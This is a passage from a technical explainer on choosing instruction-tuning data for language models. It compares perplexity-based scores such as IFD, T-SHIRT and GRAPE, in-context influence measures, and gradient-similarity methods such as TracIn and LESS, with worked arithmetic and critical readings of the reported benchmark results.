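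A value above 1 means that the question makes the answer less predictable. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the two don't belong together, and discarded such pairs. The cutoff can't catch every mismatch. If a question about tides is paired with a recipe for soup, the question may lower the recipe's loss only from 2.0 to 1.96, for a score of 0.98. A method that selects the highest scores below 1 would rank that pair near the top, because the scores it prefers are the ones closest to the cutoff for faulty pairs.

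Before scoring any data in the 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B for one pass on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters of instructions. They used this model to compute the scores, then trained a fresh copy of LLaMA on the top-scoring examples. Initial training on about 300 examples worked as well as training on more. With no initial training, the method still beat full-data training when it kept 10% of Alpaca.

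Three people compared answers to 100 instructions. The model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca won 49, tied 25 and lost 26 against the full-data model. The model trained on the top 10% of WizardLM's 70,000 examples won 37, tied 32 and lost 31 against the model trained on all of them. But both scored lower than the full-data models on MMLU, with 36.5 against 41.7 for Alpaca and 33.1 against 37.8 for WizardLM. With ChatGPT as the judge, models trained on random subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% of Alpaca lost to the full-data model and to models trained on subsets selected by IFD, but the paper doesn't give the number of random draws.

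*Superfiltering* reduced the compute needed for the score by skipping the practice stage and using GPT-2 as the selection model. It also divides perplexities instead of losses, so the two examples above score e^(1.2 − 2.0) = 0.45 and e^(1.9 − 2.0) = 0.90. The dividing line is still 1, but the order of examples can change because this version depends on the difference between the losses, not their ratio. An answer with losses of 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0.5 by the original formula, below the first example's 0.6. By the newer formula it scores 0.82, above that example's 0.45.

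Llama 2 7B trained on 5% of Alpaca got a winning score of 1.133 against the full-data model when GPT-2 was used to select the examples, and 1.303 when Llama 2 itself was used. Scoring took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 with Llama 2, so GPT-2 is a usable substitute. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.68, but only 28% of the top 5% was the same. On Alpaca-GPT4, which has the same instructions with better responses from GPT-4, people preferred the model trained on GPT-2's 5% in 49 comparisons and the full-data model in 46, so most of the advantage disappeared. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that on OpenHermes 2.5, a pool of about a million examples, both IFD and highest-loss selection averaged below the worst of five random draws.

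### Ignoring the filler

IFD averages over all the tokens in an answer, including many that have nothing to do with the question. Once a response has mentioned a famous scientist called "Albert", the model expects "Einstein" whatever the question was. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, measured this effect for each token:

Δ = log p(token | question, earlier tokens) − log p(token | earlier tokens)

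The perplexity version of IFD equals exp(−average Δ). If every token has a Δ of 0.01, the score is 0.99, close to the maximum, even though the question barely helps predict any of them. About 22% of response tokens in Alpaca-GPT4 have a Δ between −0.01 and 0.01 under GPT-2.

T-SHIRT ranks all the tokens in the pool by the size of Δ, ignoring its sign, and averages only over the top 75% or 50%. Suppose an answer's four tokens have Δ values of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0. Its IFD is e^(−0.3) = 0.74. Dropping the two zeros lowers the score to e^(−0.6) = 0.55, so filler no longer raises the answer's score. Some answers still score near 1 because the question makes some tokens likelier and others less likely by similar amounts. These aren't obviously good training examples.

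T-SHIRT also checks whether a score is stable. Fu and colleagues found an arithmetic example whose score dropped sharply when they changed "average" to "mean" in the question. Paraphrasing every example would be slow, so the method adds small random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens and recomputes the score 30 times. It shortlists the examples with the highest average scores, twice as many as the budget allows, and keeps the half whose scores vary least.

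Fu and colleagues chose 5% of Alpaca-GPT4's 52,000 examples and tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six scored against fixed answers and two scored by an AI judge. The eight include GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 42.2 | 32.8 | 52.5 | 77.1 |
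| Random 5% | 43.0 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 33.1 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| IFD | 46.9 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 86.5 |
| T-SHIRT (75% of tokens) | 47.7 | 53.8 | 57.5 | 87.2 |

T-SHIRT beats random selection by 4.7 points with Llama and 7.8 with Qwen, but most of each lead comes from GSM8K. Without that test, the leads are 2.1 and 1.2 points. The paper gives one random-selection result per model and reports no repeats. Qwen's GSM8K score of 33.1 with random selection looks like a chance result, since the same model scored 77.1 after training on the whole pool from which the random examples came. T-SHIRT leads IFD by less than a point, and IFD scores about the same as choosing the longest responses, which requires no model.

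In a second test, Fu and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from Magpie, a pool of 300,000 synthetic examples, and trained Qwen2.5 7B on them. On the six fixed-answer tests, the model averaged 69.2 with examples chosen by T-SHIRT, 69.0 with IFD and 68.3 with the longest responses. Fu and colleagues left out random selection, citing limited resources.

### Responses the model already finds likely

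*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces GRAPE, which uses the same forward pass for the opposite purpose. GRAPE starts with several responses to each instruction, written by different models, and keeps the one to which the model about to be trained gives the highest probability. The paper argues that fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and that unfamiliar text can distort what the model learned earlier or teach it accidental patterns. The published formula uses the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every token, so without a correction for length it would favour short responses.

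The main experiment used 350,400 instructions from the training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, another open model, with 1.03 million responses in all. The figures are averages over tests of chat, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Responses used | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely (GRAPE) | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
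| Least likely | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| All | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

All three models did better when trained on the most likely responses than on random ones, and better on random ones than on the least likely. This consistency makes chance a less likely explanation, though the paper gives only one random result for each model. An earlier test on UltraInteract, with about 80,800 reasoning and programming problems, had no random baseline of equal size. In that test, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 56.7 with GRAPE's choices and 42.9 with responses from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model that supplied any, so the strongest model's responses aren't necessarily the best for a given model to learn from.

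IFD compares different instructions and selects examples that the model handles badly. GRAPE compares different answers to the same instruction and selects the most likely one, so the two methods conflict less than they seem to. A low loss on an instruction's only response may mean that the task is too easy to be worth teaching. When several responses all solve the task, the one with the lowest loss is probably the one whose wording and reasoning steps are most familiar to the model. A developer could therefore choose difficult instructions and then give each its most likely response. The underlying theories of learning still conflict, since IFD's implies that useful examples correct the model a lot and GRAPE's implies that they change it only a little.

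GRAPE also depends on the responses having already been checked, because a likely response can be wrong and the score doesn't detect that. In the UltraInteract test, Zhang and colleagues removed generated solutions with wrong answers. In the main test, they took only the winning responses from the preference data.

Preferring likely text also fails at the extreme, when a model trains on its own output. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 after training on solutions from an already fine-tuned copy of itself, compared with 36.8 after training on the original UltraInteract data. For Mistral 7B, the averages were 28.4 and 32.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to a lack of variety in the solutions.

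### Examples as demonstrations

A language model can also learn a task from a worked example in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Two recent scores use this ability, called in-context learning, to estimate the effect of training with little compute.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, proposed the Model Instruction Weakness Value (MIWV). For each candidate, the selector finds the most similar other example in the pool and puts it in the prompt as a demonstration. Then

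MIWV = loss on the candidate's answer with the demonstration − loss without it.

If the demonstration lowers the loss from 1.6 to 1.0, the MIWV is −0.6, and the model evidently needs only a hint. If the loss rises to 1.9, the MIWV is 0.3. Jiang and colleagues infer from a rise that the model lacks the skill, so they keep the examples with the highest values. The loss can also rise because nothing in the pool resembles the candidate, which they welcome as a source of diversity. But it can also rise because the candidate's answer is wrong and a correct demonstration leads the model to give it an even lower probability. Like IFD, MIWV can therefore favour bad data, and it has no cutoff to remove any.

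Llama 2 7B trained on the 1% of Alpaca that MIWV selected (520 examples) had a winning score of 1.127 against the model trained on the full dataset. The score was 1.248 with 15% of Alpaca and 1.048 with 1% of WizardLM. All three scores are averages of three runs. The only test of random selection used LLaMA 7B on Alpaca, and models trained on random subsets of 1% to 15% always lost to the full-data model. When MIWV and IFD each selected 1% of the data for LLaMA 7B, MIWV scored 1.14 and IFD scored 0.94.

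In MIWV, the candidate is the question to be answered. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, instead asked whether the candidate helps as a demonstration for other examples. An earlier method, NUGGETS, had done this with a fixed set of about 1,000 test examples, counting how many each candidate improved. NUGGETS takes so much computing that Xia and colleagues gave up on using it for pools of a million candidates.

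Han and Huang gave each candidate its own small set of test examples. They grouped its nearest neighbours in the pool into clusters and kept the most complex instruction from each. They measured the candidate's influence on a test example by how much it lowered that example's IFD, and multiplied this by (1 − cosine similarity)/2 so that helping a less similar example counted for more. For example, a drop in IFD from 0.90 to 0.75 contributes 0.015 at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.045 at a similarity of 0.4. The candidate's score was the average of these contributions. They then selected candidates in order of score, skipping any that were too similar to one already chosen.

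The gains over IFD are small, and IFD did better in one of the four comparisons. Using 10% of the data, Llama 3.1 8B got a winning score of 1.215 on Alpaca-GPT4, compared with 1.198 for IFD, but only 1.169 on WizardLM, compared with 1.186 for IFD. Mistral 7B got 1.261 on Alpaca-GPT4, compared with 1.248 for IFD, and 1.308 on WizardLM, compared with 1.294 for IFD. None of these comparisons includes random selection.

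That baseline appears only in a medical experiment that trains on 30% of MedQuAD, a set of medical questions and answers. On MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, Llama scored 46.0 with the selected data, 29.5 with random data and 44.2 with the full dataset. On the medical part of MMLU, it scored 65.3 with the selected data, 45.7 with random data and 71.3 with the full dataset. The paper gives only one result for random data per model. There is no obvious reason for a random 30% of a dataset to do so much worse than the whole, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of selection.

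The paper's abstract says that an example's difficulty (IFD) and its influence are negatively related, but the paper reports positive rank correlations of 0.39 for Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 for WizardLM. The relationship nearly vanishes at the top of the rankings. The hardest 10% and the most influential 10% share 10% of their examples in Alpaca-GPT4 and 14% in WizardLM, where about 10% would be expected by chance. The hardest examples are therefore little more likely than others to be among those that help the model most with related tasks. The study measures influence by placing an example in the prompt as a demonstration, which only approximates the effect of training on it. Gradients estimate that effect more directly.

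## How does gradient similarity pick examples?

Gradient similarity is based on the idea that training on a candidate example should help with a task if the parameter changes that lower the loss on the candidate also lower the loss on a query example from that task.

### The effect of one training step

Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on a candidate z, and g(z′) the gradient of the loss on a query example z′, both at the current parameters θ. If the parameters change by a small amount Δ, the new loss on the query is approximately

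ℓ(θ + Δ; z′) ≈ ℓ(θ; z′) + g(z′) · Δ.

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add the results. This is a first-order expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope near the current parameters. In plain gradient descent, training on z changes the parameters by Δ = −η g(z), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Substituting this gives

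change in the query's loss ≈ −η g(z′) · g(z).

Training on the candidate lowers the query's loss if the inner product of their gradients is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. If the gradients are at right angles, the inner product is zero and the step barely changes the query's loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the query's gradient is (1, 0) and a candidate's gradient is (3, 3). The inner product is 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 3, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the formula predicts that a training step on the candidate will reduce the query's loss by 0.03. The real fall also depends on how the slope changes during the step. Suppose the query's loss is half the square of the first parameter, which starts at 1. The step takes the parameter to 0.97 and the loss from 0.5 to 0.4705, a fall of 0.0295. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted fall would be 0.3 and the real fall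 only 0.255.

The estimate is therefore good only for small steps, which fine-tuning uses. In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) derived a version with a second-order term, which accounts for the curvature of the loss. They found the term was negligible at their learning rate of 0.00002.

### Adding up a whole training run

Training takes many steps and usually goes through each example several times. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020, usually cited as Pruthi et al.) defines the influence of a training example on a query as the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used the example. If every step uses a single example, these influences add up exactly to the query's total improvement. For instance, if training lowers the query's loss from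 2.0 to 0.5, the influences of all the training examples sum to 1.5.

Measuring influence this way would mean checking the query's loss after every step. Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, replaces each measured fall with the estimate from the last section. Its practical version computes the estimate only at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ g(z; θᵢ) · g(z′; θᵢ), over checkpoints i = 1, …, k

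If the inner product is 5 at a checkpoint with a learning rate of 0.02, and −2 at a later one with a rate of 0.01, the score is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints. It also assumes plain gradient descent with one example per step. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this second assumption unrealistic. Real training averages the gradients of a batch, so each of the b examples in a batch gets 1/b of the credit. This is easy to correct for by dividing every score by b, which doesn't change the ranking.

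Garima and colleagues checked the first-order estimate on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. But that network had 240,000 parameters, and Llama 2 7B has nearly 30,000 times as many.

They designed TracIn to explain the predictions of trained models and to find errors in training data. In one test they gave 10% of the images in a training set a plausible but wrong label, then ranked all the images by their influence on themselves. This self-influence is the inner product of an image's gradient with itself, and it is large when the model gives the image's label a low probability. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the top 20% from two older methods contained less than half.

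Influence functions, an older method, estimate what would happen if developers removed an example and retrained the model. They require inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, and they assume that training has fully converged. TracIn avoids both the inversion and the assumption. It can also score an example that was never part of the training run, by estimating what would have happened if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint, so developers can score a pool of candidates before training on them.

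### LESS, step by step

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn for targeted selection of instruction data. (This is a different Xia from the one behind *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*.) Scoring the candidates requires checkpoints from a training run, but the data for that run hasn't been chosen yet. LESS therefore starts with a short warmup, which trains the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (passes through that sample) and saves a checkpoint after each.

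The warmup uses low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced to fine-tune models with far fewer trainable parameters. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Training changes only the thin matrices. An attention matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. At the rank of 128 that Xia and colleagues used, the two thin matrices measure 4,096 × 128 and 128 × 4,096 and have about 1 million entries in total. The whole model then has 135 million trainable parameters, less than 2% of the original number, and the gradients have correspondingly fewer entries.

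Next, LESS computes the step that training would take on each candidate. Language model developers rarely use plain gradient descent. They use Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Its step is roughly

Γ = m / √v,

after the candidate's own gradient has entered both averages. Dividing by √v evens out the parameters, so that one whose gradients are usually tiny can still move. Suppose a candidate's gradient is (10, 0.2), and recent gradients for the two parameters have had typical sizes of 10 and 0.1. If we ignore the earlier gradients in m, Adam's step is proportional to (1, 2). The raw gradient points almost entirely along the first parameter, but the model would move mostly along the second.

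LESS therefore replaces g(z) with Γ(z), computed using the averages that Adam built up during the warmup. Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* explains why the query keeps its raw gradient. The derivation uses the slope of the query's loss and the step that training takes, and training takes no step on the query.

Vectors with 135 million entries are still too large to store for every candidate, so LESS compresses each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection, as CRDS-R does with hidden states. Each number is the sum of all 135 million entries after each entry is multiplied by a random plus or minus one, with the same signs used for every example. If two gradients are at right angles, the cosine between their compressed versions is typically within about 0.01 of zero.

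Computing the compressed candidates took 48 hours on a single GPU, but they don't depend on the query, so developers can store them and reuse them for other tasks.

The last step compares the candidates with the query set. Many benchmarks consist of subtasks, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU. LESS averages the query gradients within each subtask, compares the candidate with every average, and keeps the best result:

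score(z) = max over subtasks j of Σᵢ η̄ᵢ cos( ḡⱼ(θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ) )

Here ḡⱼ is the average query gradient for subtask j, the sum runs over the four checkpoints, and η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate in epoch i. The learning rate is averaged because it changes within an epoch, and a candidate could otherwise score higher just because it came up when the rate was high.

LESS ranks each candidate by its highest score in any one subject, which favors examples that score well in a single subject. If one candidate scores 0.30 for law and 0 for chemistry, and another scores 0.18 for both, LESS ranks the first higher, although the second has the higher average. LESS then trains the model on the top 5% of the pool.

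### Why LESS compares only directions

The derivation gives an inner product, but LESS uses the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the sizes of both vectors, so only the angle between them matters. Xia and colleagues made this change because a gradient's size depends strongly on the length of the response.

An example's gradient is the average of its response tokens' gradients. Averaging cancels much of what differs between the tokens' gradients, as it does with batches of examples, and it cancels more in a longer response. Suppose each token's gradient has a part of size 1 shared across the response and an independent random part of size 3. A one-token response then has a gradient of size √(1 + 9) = 3.2. In a 100-token response, the random part shrinks to 3/√100 = 0.3, and the gradient's size is √(1 + 0.09) = 1.04.

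Xia and colleagues sketch this explanation but doubt its assumption of independence, because the tokens of a response are related to one another. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that gradient size falls roughly in proportion to 1/log T for a response of T tokens. At that rate, a response of 1,000 tokens would have a third of the gradient size of one with 10. The paper suggests that this happens because long responses contain a larger share of unimportant tokens. Nikdan and colleagues also found that longer responses have smaller gradients, on four datasets and throughout training. *LearnAlign* (2025) found the same in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers.

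The effect on selection is easy to see with the query gradient (1, 0) from before:

| Candidate | Gradient | Inner product with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short response | (3, 3) | 3 | 0.71 |
| Long response | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The inner product ranks the short response first, and the cosine ranks the long one first. The inner product correctly predicts which response helps more in a single step, because at the same learning rate the short response lowers the query's loss more than three times as much. But the short response also moves the second parameter as far as the first, which does nothing for the query and may disturb other abilities. If both steps covered the same distance, the long response would help the query more.

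Xia and colleagues selected data for Llama 2 7B both ways. The table gives the trained model's score on three benchmarks and, in brackets, the average number of response tokens in the selected examples. In TyDiQA, the model answers questions about a given passage in one of nine languages.

| Benchmark | Random | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
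| TyDiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selection by inner product picked very short responses and did worse than random selection on two of the three benchmarks. Using cosine similarity instead fixed this, although it still picked short responses for MMLU. That is probably appropriate because MMLU answers are single letters.

The cosine also depends on length. In the simple model above, averaging over many tokens leaves mostly the common part of the gradient. If that part lies along the query's gradient, the cosine rises from 0.32 for one token to 0.96 for 100 tokens. This would favour long responses, but real selections don't show this pattern. *TRIM* (2025) found that examples chosen for GSM8K averaged 323 tokens with LESS and 446 with its own method. It treats the difference as a remaining bias towards short examples.

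Xia and colleagues think the real remedy would be to select individual tokens, since only some tokens in a response help with the query. They judged that this would take too much computation because it requires a separate gradient for each token.

### What the cosine throws away

A gradient of (0.009, 0.001) has the same cosine with the query as (0.9, 0.1), but training on it would help only a hundredth as much. An example the model has already learned can therefore get a top score even though its gradient is small.

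Some later methods take size into account again. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, selected long worked solutions to mathematics problems to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first removed the directions that most candidates' gradients share. Then they multiplied each candidate's cosine with the query gradients by the size of the part of its gradient that lies in the space those query gradients span. With 3,000 examples, the model averaged 46.5 on four sets of competition problems, compared with 45.9 when selecting by direction alone, 44.7 by size alone and 41.4 at random. Size is therefore somewhat informative, although adding it to direction gained less than a point. LearnAlign replaces gradient size with a measure based on how often the model already solves a problem. This measure doesn't depend directly on response length.

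Gradient size can also mislead, because outliers have large gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that this inflates their estimated influence. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified examples from some of their lists because these examples had a strong influence on almost everything.

Experiments in reinforcement learning also favour the cosine over the inner product. When *GradAlign* (2026) corrupted half of the rewards, the cosine separated clean examples from corrupted ones better, and the model trained on its selections performed better. *CompassPlay* (2026) compared the two scores in a pair of runs with the same random seed. The inner product led early, but over the last quarter of training the cosine was ahead by 2.3 points on familiar kinds of problem and 3.0 on unfamiliar ones. A single pair of runs is weak evidence, but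 one would expect the inner product to lead early because it favours large steps.

Using the cosine also complicates the Adam correction. Nikdan and colleagues split Adam's step into a part left over from earlier steps, which is the same for every candidate, and a part due to the candidate's own gradient. The shared part adds the same amount to every inner product, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it can change the ranking by cosine because it also affects the vector length used to normalize each score. Their own method compares only the part due to the candidate's gradient.

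### The 2024 experiments

Xia and colleagues built a pool of about 270,000 examples. FLAN V2, a collection of conventional language tasks, and CoT, a set of questions answered with step-by-step reasoning, each supplied 100,000. Two human-written sets supplied the rest, with about 56,000 conversations from Open Assistant and 15,000 examples from Dolly. None of the sources obviously matched the test tasks. The query sets were small, with 285 examples for MMLU, 69 for BBH and only nine for TyDiQA, one per language.

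The three models trained in these experiments date from 2023 and are far behind current ones. In the table, "own" means the model being trained also computed the scores, and "7B" means Llama 2 7B computed them for another model. Results for selected subsets are averages over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Full pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% (own) | LESS 5% (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
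| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | – |
| Llama 2 7B, TyDiQA | 46.4 | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 | – |
| Llama 2 7B, BBH | 38.3 | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 | – |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, TyDiQA | 53.1 | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, BBH | 46.2 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Mistral 7B, TyDiQA | 49.6 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
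| Mistral 7B, BBH | 54.9 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases when the model being trained was also used to select the data. The advantage ranges from 0.6 to 3.7 points in the table, although the paper describes it as 2 to 5 points. The smallest gap, for Llama 2 13B on MMLU, is within the variation between runs.

LESS beat the full pool in five of the nine cases, on TyDiQA with all three models and on MMLU and BBH with Mistral only. Xia and colleagues suggest that some examples in the full pool are irrelevant or harmful for a given task. The Mistral result on BBH partly supports this, because a random 5% also beat the full pool there. Selection therefore accounts for only half of LESS's three-point gain over the full pool in that case. All models trained for four epochs, so those trained on the full pool took about 20 times as many steps as those trained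 on 5%. Some of the harm may therefore come from the amount of training rather than from particular examples.

On MMLU, Llama 2 13B and Mistral scored lower after fine-tuning than their base models did, whichever training data was used, and LESS only made the drop smaller. The pool may have contained little about the subjects in MMLU that these models didn't already know.

On Llama 2 7B, LESS also beat three methods that use the query set and need less compute. BM25 came closest, with 47.6 on MMLU, 52.7 on TyDiQA and 39.8 on BBH. DSIR, which matches short word sequences, and a method that compares hidden states at the last token both did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks. The hidden-state method was a weaker version of RDS+, and later comparisons have been less favourable to LESS.

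Two further tests used ten query examples each. On TruthfulQA, training on the 5% of the data that LESS chose gave a score of 48.0, compared with 44.0 for the full pool. On GSM8K, LESS beat random selection but scored 21.0, compared with 30.5 for the full pool. The CoT data contain many problems like those in GSM8K, so a 5% budget forced LESS to discard a lot of useful examples.

When Xia and colleagues trained on the query examples themselves, the models did worse than with LESS in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, even though the score would rate those examples highest because nothing matches a query's gradient better than the query itself. On TyDiQA, training Mistral on the nine query examples lowered its score from 49.6 to 45.4. GradAlign reports a similar result in reinforcement learning, where training on the query problems improved results on those problems but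 not on the test sets. The score estimates the value of one small step, and it doesn't account for the memorisation that comes from repeating that step on a few examples.

### Which parts of the method matter

Xia and colleagues varied the method with Llama 2 7B. The figures are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Variant | Average |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.0 |
| No warmup, gradients from the base model | 46.2 |
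| No warmup, gradients from Llama 2 Chat | 46.2 |
| Warmup on 5%, one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| Warmup on 5%, four checkpoints (the default) | 49.3 |
| Warmup on 25%, four checkpoints | 49.9 |
| Warmup on the full pool, four checkpoints | 50.5 |
| Warmup on the full pool, raw gradients instead of Adam's steps | 49.7 |

Without the warmup, the method is hardly better than chance. Unlike the default, the rows without warmup also use raw gradients, because Adam's averages don't exist before training. But the last row uses raw gradients too, and it scores 3.5 points higher than the base model's gradients do, so most of the benefit must come from the warmup.

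It is less clear why the warmup helps. Xia and colleagues suspect that the model has to adapt to the particular data in the pool. Being able to follow instructions isn't enough, because Llama 2 Chat could already do that and its gradients were no better. Nikdan and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, saved a checkpoint every ten steps, and compared the gradients of unseen examples across checkpoints. The gradients' directions changed a lot in the early steps but soon settled. A gradient taken after a short warmup therefore predicts fairly well which way an example will push the model during most of the training, whereas a gradient from the base model predicts it poorly. This also explains why extending the warmup from 5% of the pool to all of it added only 1.2 points.

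Using one checkpoint instead of four lowered the score by 1.5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how models work internally, warns that estimates from only a few checkpoints may be inaccurate. A possible reason is that examples that matter early in training may look unimportant later. When Garima and colleagues used their image classifier to look for wrong labels, an early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs and a later one turned up more trucks, probably because the model learned different classes at different times.

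The Adam correction adds less. With a warmup on the full pool, using Adam's steps instead of raw gradients raised the average score by 0.8 points, though raw gradients did slightly better on TyDiQA (58.1 against 57.9). Xia and colleagues also tried keeping only the sign of each gradient entry, a common approximation to Adam early in training, but this averaged just 47.8.

The projection can be much smaller without losing much performance. In single runs, cutting it from 8,192 to 1,024 dimensions lowered the average score from 49.7 to 48.4, still well above random selection.

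### Small models as selectors

One model's gradients can help choose training data for another. In the rightmost column of the main results, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B both did better on all three benchmarks with data chosen using Llama 2 7B's gradients than with random data. Compared with data chosen using each model's own gradients, this data gave better results in three of the six cases, equal results in one and worse results in two.

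This makes the method more practical, since a developer can score the pool once with a small model. But a model's own gradients had no clear advantage in these tests, which raises a doubt about what the scores measure. Those gradients ought to work best if examples should suit the model that will train on them, as the case for informative sampling assumes. Xia and colleagues point out that selections should transfer when the inner products between examples' gradients are similar in both models. In that case, the scores mostly measure how similar examples are to each other, and little of what a particular model still has to learn.

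Transfer has limits, though. Xia and colleagues also used Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes, to select data for TyDiQA, with one run per combination:

| Model trained | Random 5% | Chosen by Pythia 14M | Chosen by Pythia 1B | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 12.3 | 12.9 | 17.2 | 13.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 32.6 | 33.2 |
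| Llama 2 7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 54.0 |

Pythia 1B was a useful selector for larger models in its own family. Xia and colleagues also call the 14-million-parameter Pythia model an effective selector, although it scores zero on TyDiQA. The table gives only weak support for that, since the smaller model's choices gave Pythia 6.9B no gain over random selection and Pythia 1B a gain of less than a point. The largest gain was for Pythia 12B, but the random result there looks odd because it is lower than the 17.4 that the same model scored before any fine-tuning. For Llama 2 7B, the choices of both Pythia models were worse than random ones, so a developer can't assume that any small model will work as a selector.

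### What counts as similar

Xia and colleagues illustrate the difference between gradients and other kinds of similarity with a query from TyDiQA. It gives a passage in Bengali about the history of Bengal and asks when undivided Bengal was split in two. The answer is 1905. They looked at the candidate that each method ranked highest:

- BM25 chose an exercise in Bengali about a cricket tour, in which the model has to fill in a missing word.
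- Similarity of hidden states chose a task in Bengali that asks whether a hateful post targets someone's personal characteristics.
- LESS chose a question in English, with a passage about the history of quantum computers. It asks in which year someone showed that such a computer was possible, and the answer is 1998.

The first two candidates share the query's language, and the English one shares its task. Gradients lead to this result because only the response counts towards the loss. The gradient therefore reflects how the model would have to change to produce "1905" from the passage and the question, and finding "1998" in another passage calls for much the same change. The language of the prompt matters only as far as it affects that change.

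Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS finds examples with the same type of reasoning. The Bengali case also fits a simpler explanation, because both responses are a single year, and answers of the same form could produce similar gradients even if the reasoning differs. The sources LESS drew on don't settle the question, because both the task and the form of the answer match the target benchmark in each case. For MMLU it took mostly FLAN V2 examples, many of which are multiple-choice questions. For TyDiQA it favoured Dolly, which has many questions about a passage, and for BBH it chose mainly step-by-step solutions from CoT.

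The lowest-scoring examples are harder to interpret. No candidate had a negative score for MMLU, but some did for TyDiQA and BBH. According to the derivation, training on those examples should make the model worse at the task. Xia and colleagues read the lowest-scoring examples and found no pattern. One for TyDiQA is a list of useful things to have on a desert island, including a hockey skate and the cord from a hair dryer.

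## Where do gradient scores go wrong?

The estimate behind LESS is accurate for one example and one small training step. Most of the problems arise because selection applies it to thousands of examples over a whole training run.

### Two copies of the same example

LESS scores each candidate separately and takes the best, as if the benefits of the chosen examples simply added up. A small calculation shows why they don't. Suppose a model has two parameters, currently 1 and 0.8, and the query's loss is half the sum of their squares, or 0.82. The query's gradient is then (1, 0.8). Candidates A and A′ are copies of each other with the gradient (1, 0), and candidate B has the gradient (0, 1). The inner product with the query is 1 for each copy and 0.8 for B, so a selector with room for two takes both copies. With a learning rate of 0.5 and fixed candidate gradients, the results are:

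| Pair | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The predicted fall in loss for the two copies is larger than the entire loss. The first copy lowers the loss by 0.375 and the second by only 0.125, because the first parameter is already closer to its best value. Using B instead of the second copy would have lowered it by 0.275. Cosines don't help, since they rank the candidates in the same order. Real learning rates are far smaller, but the same overlap builds up over hundreds of steps.

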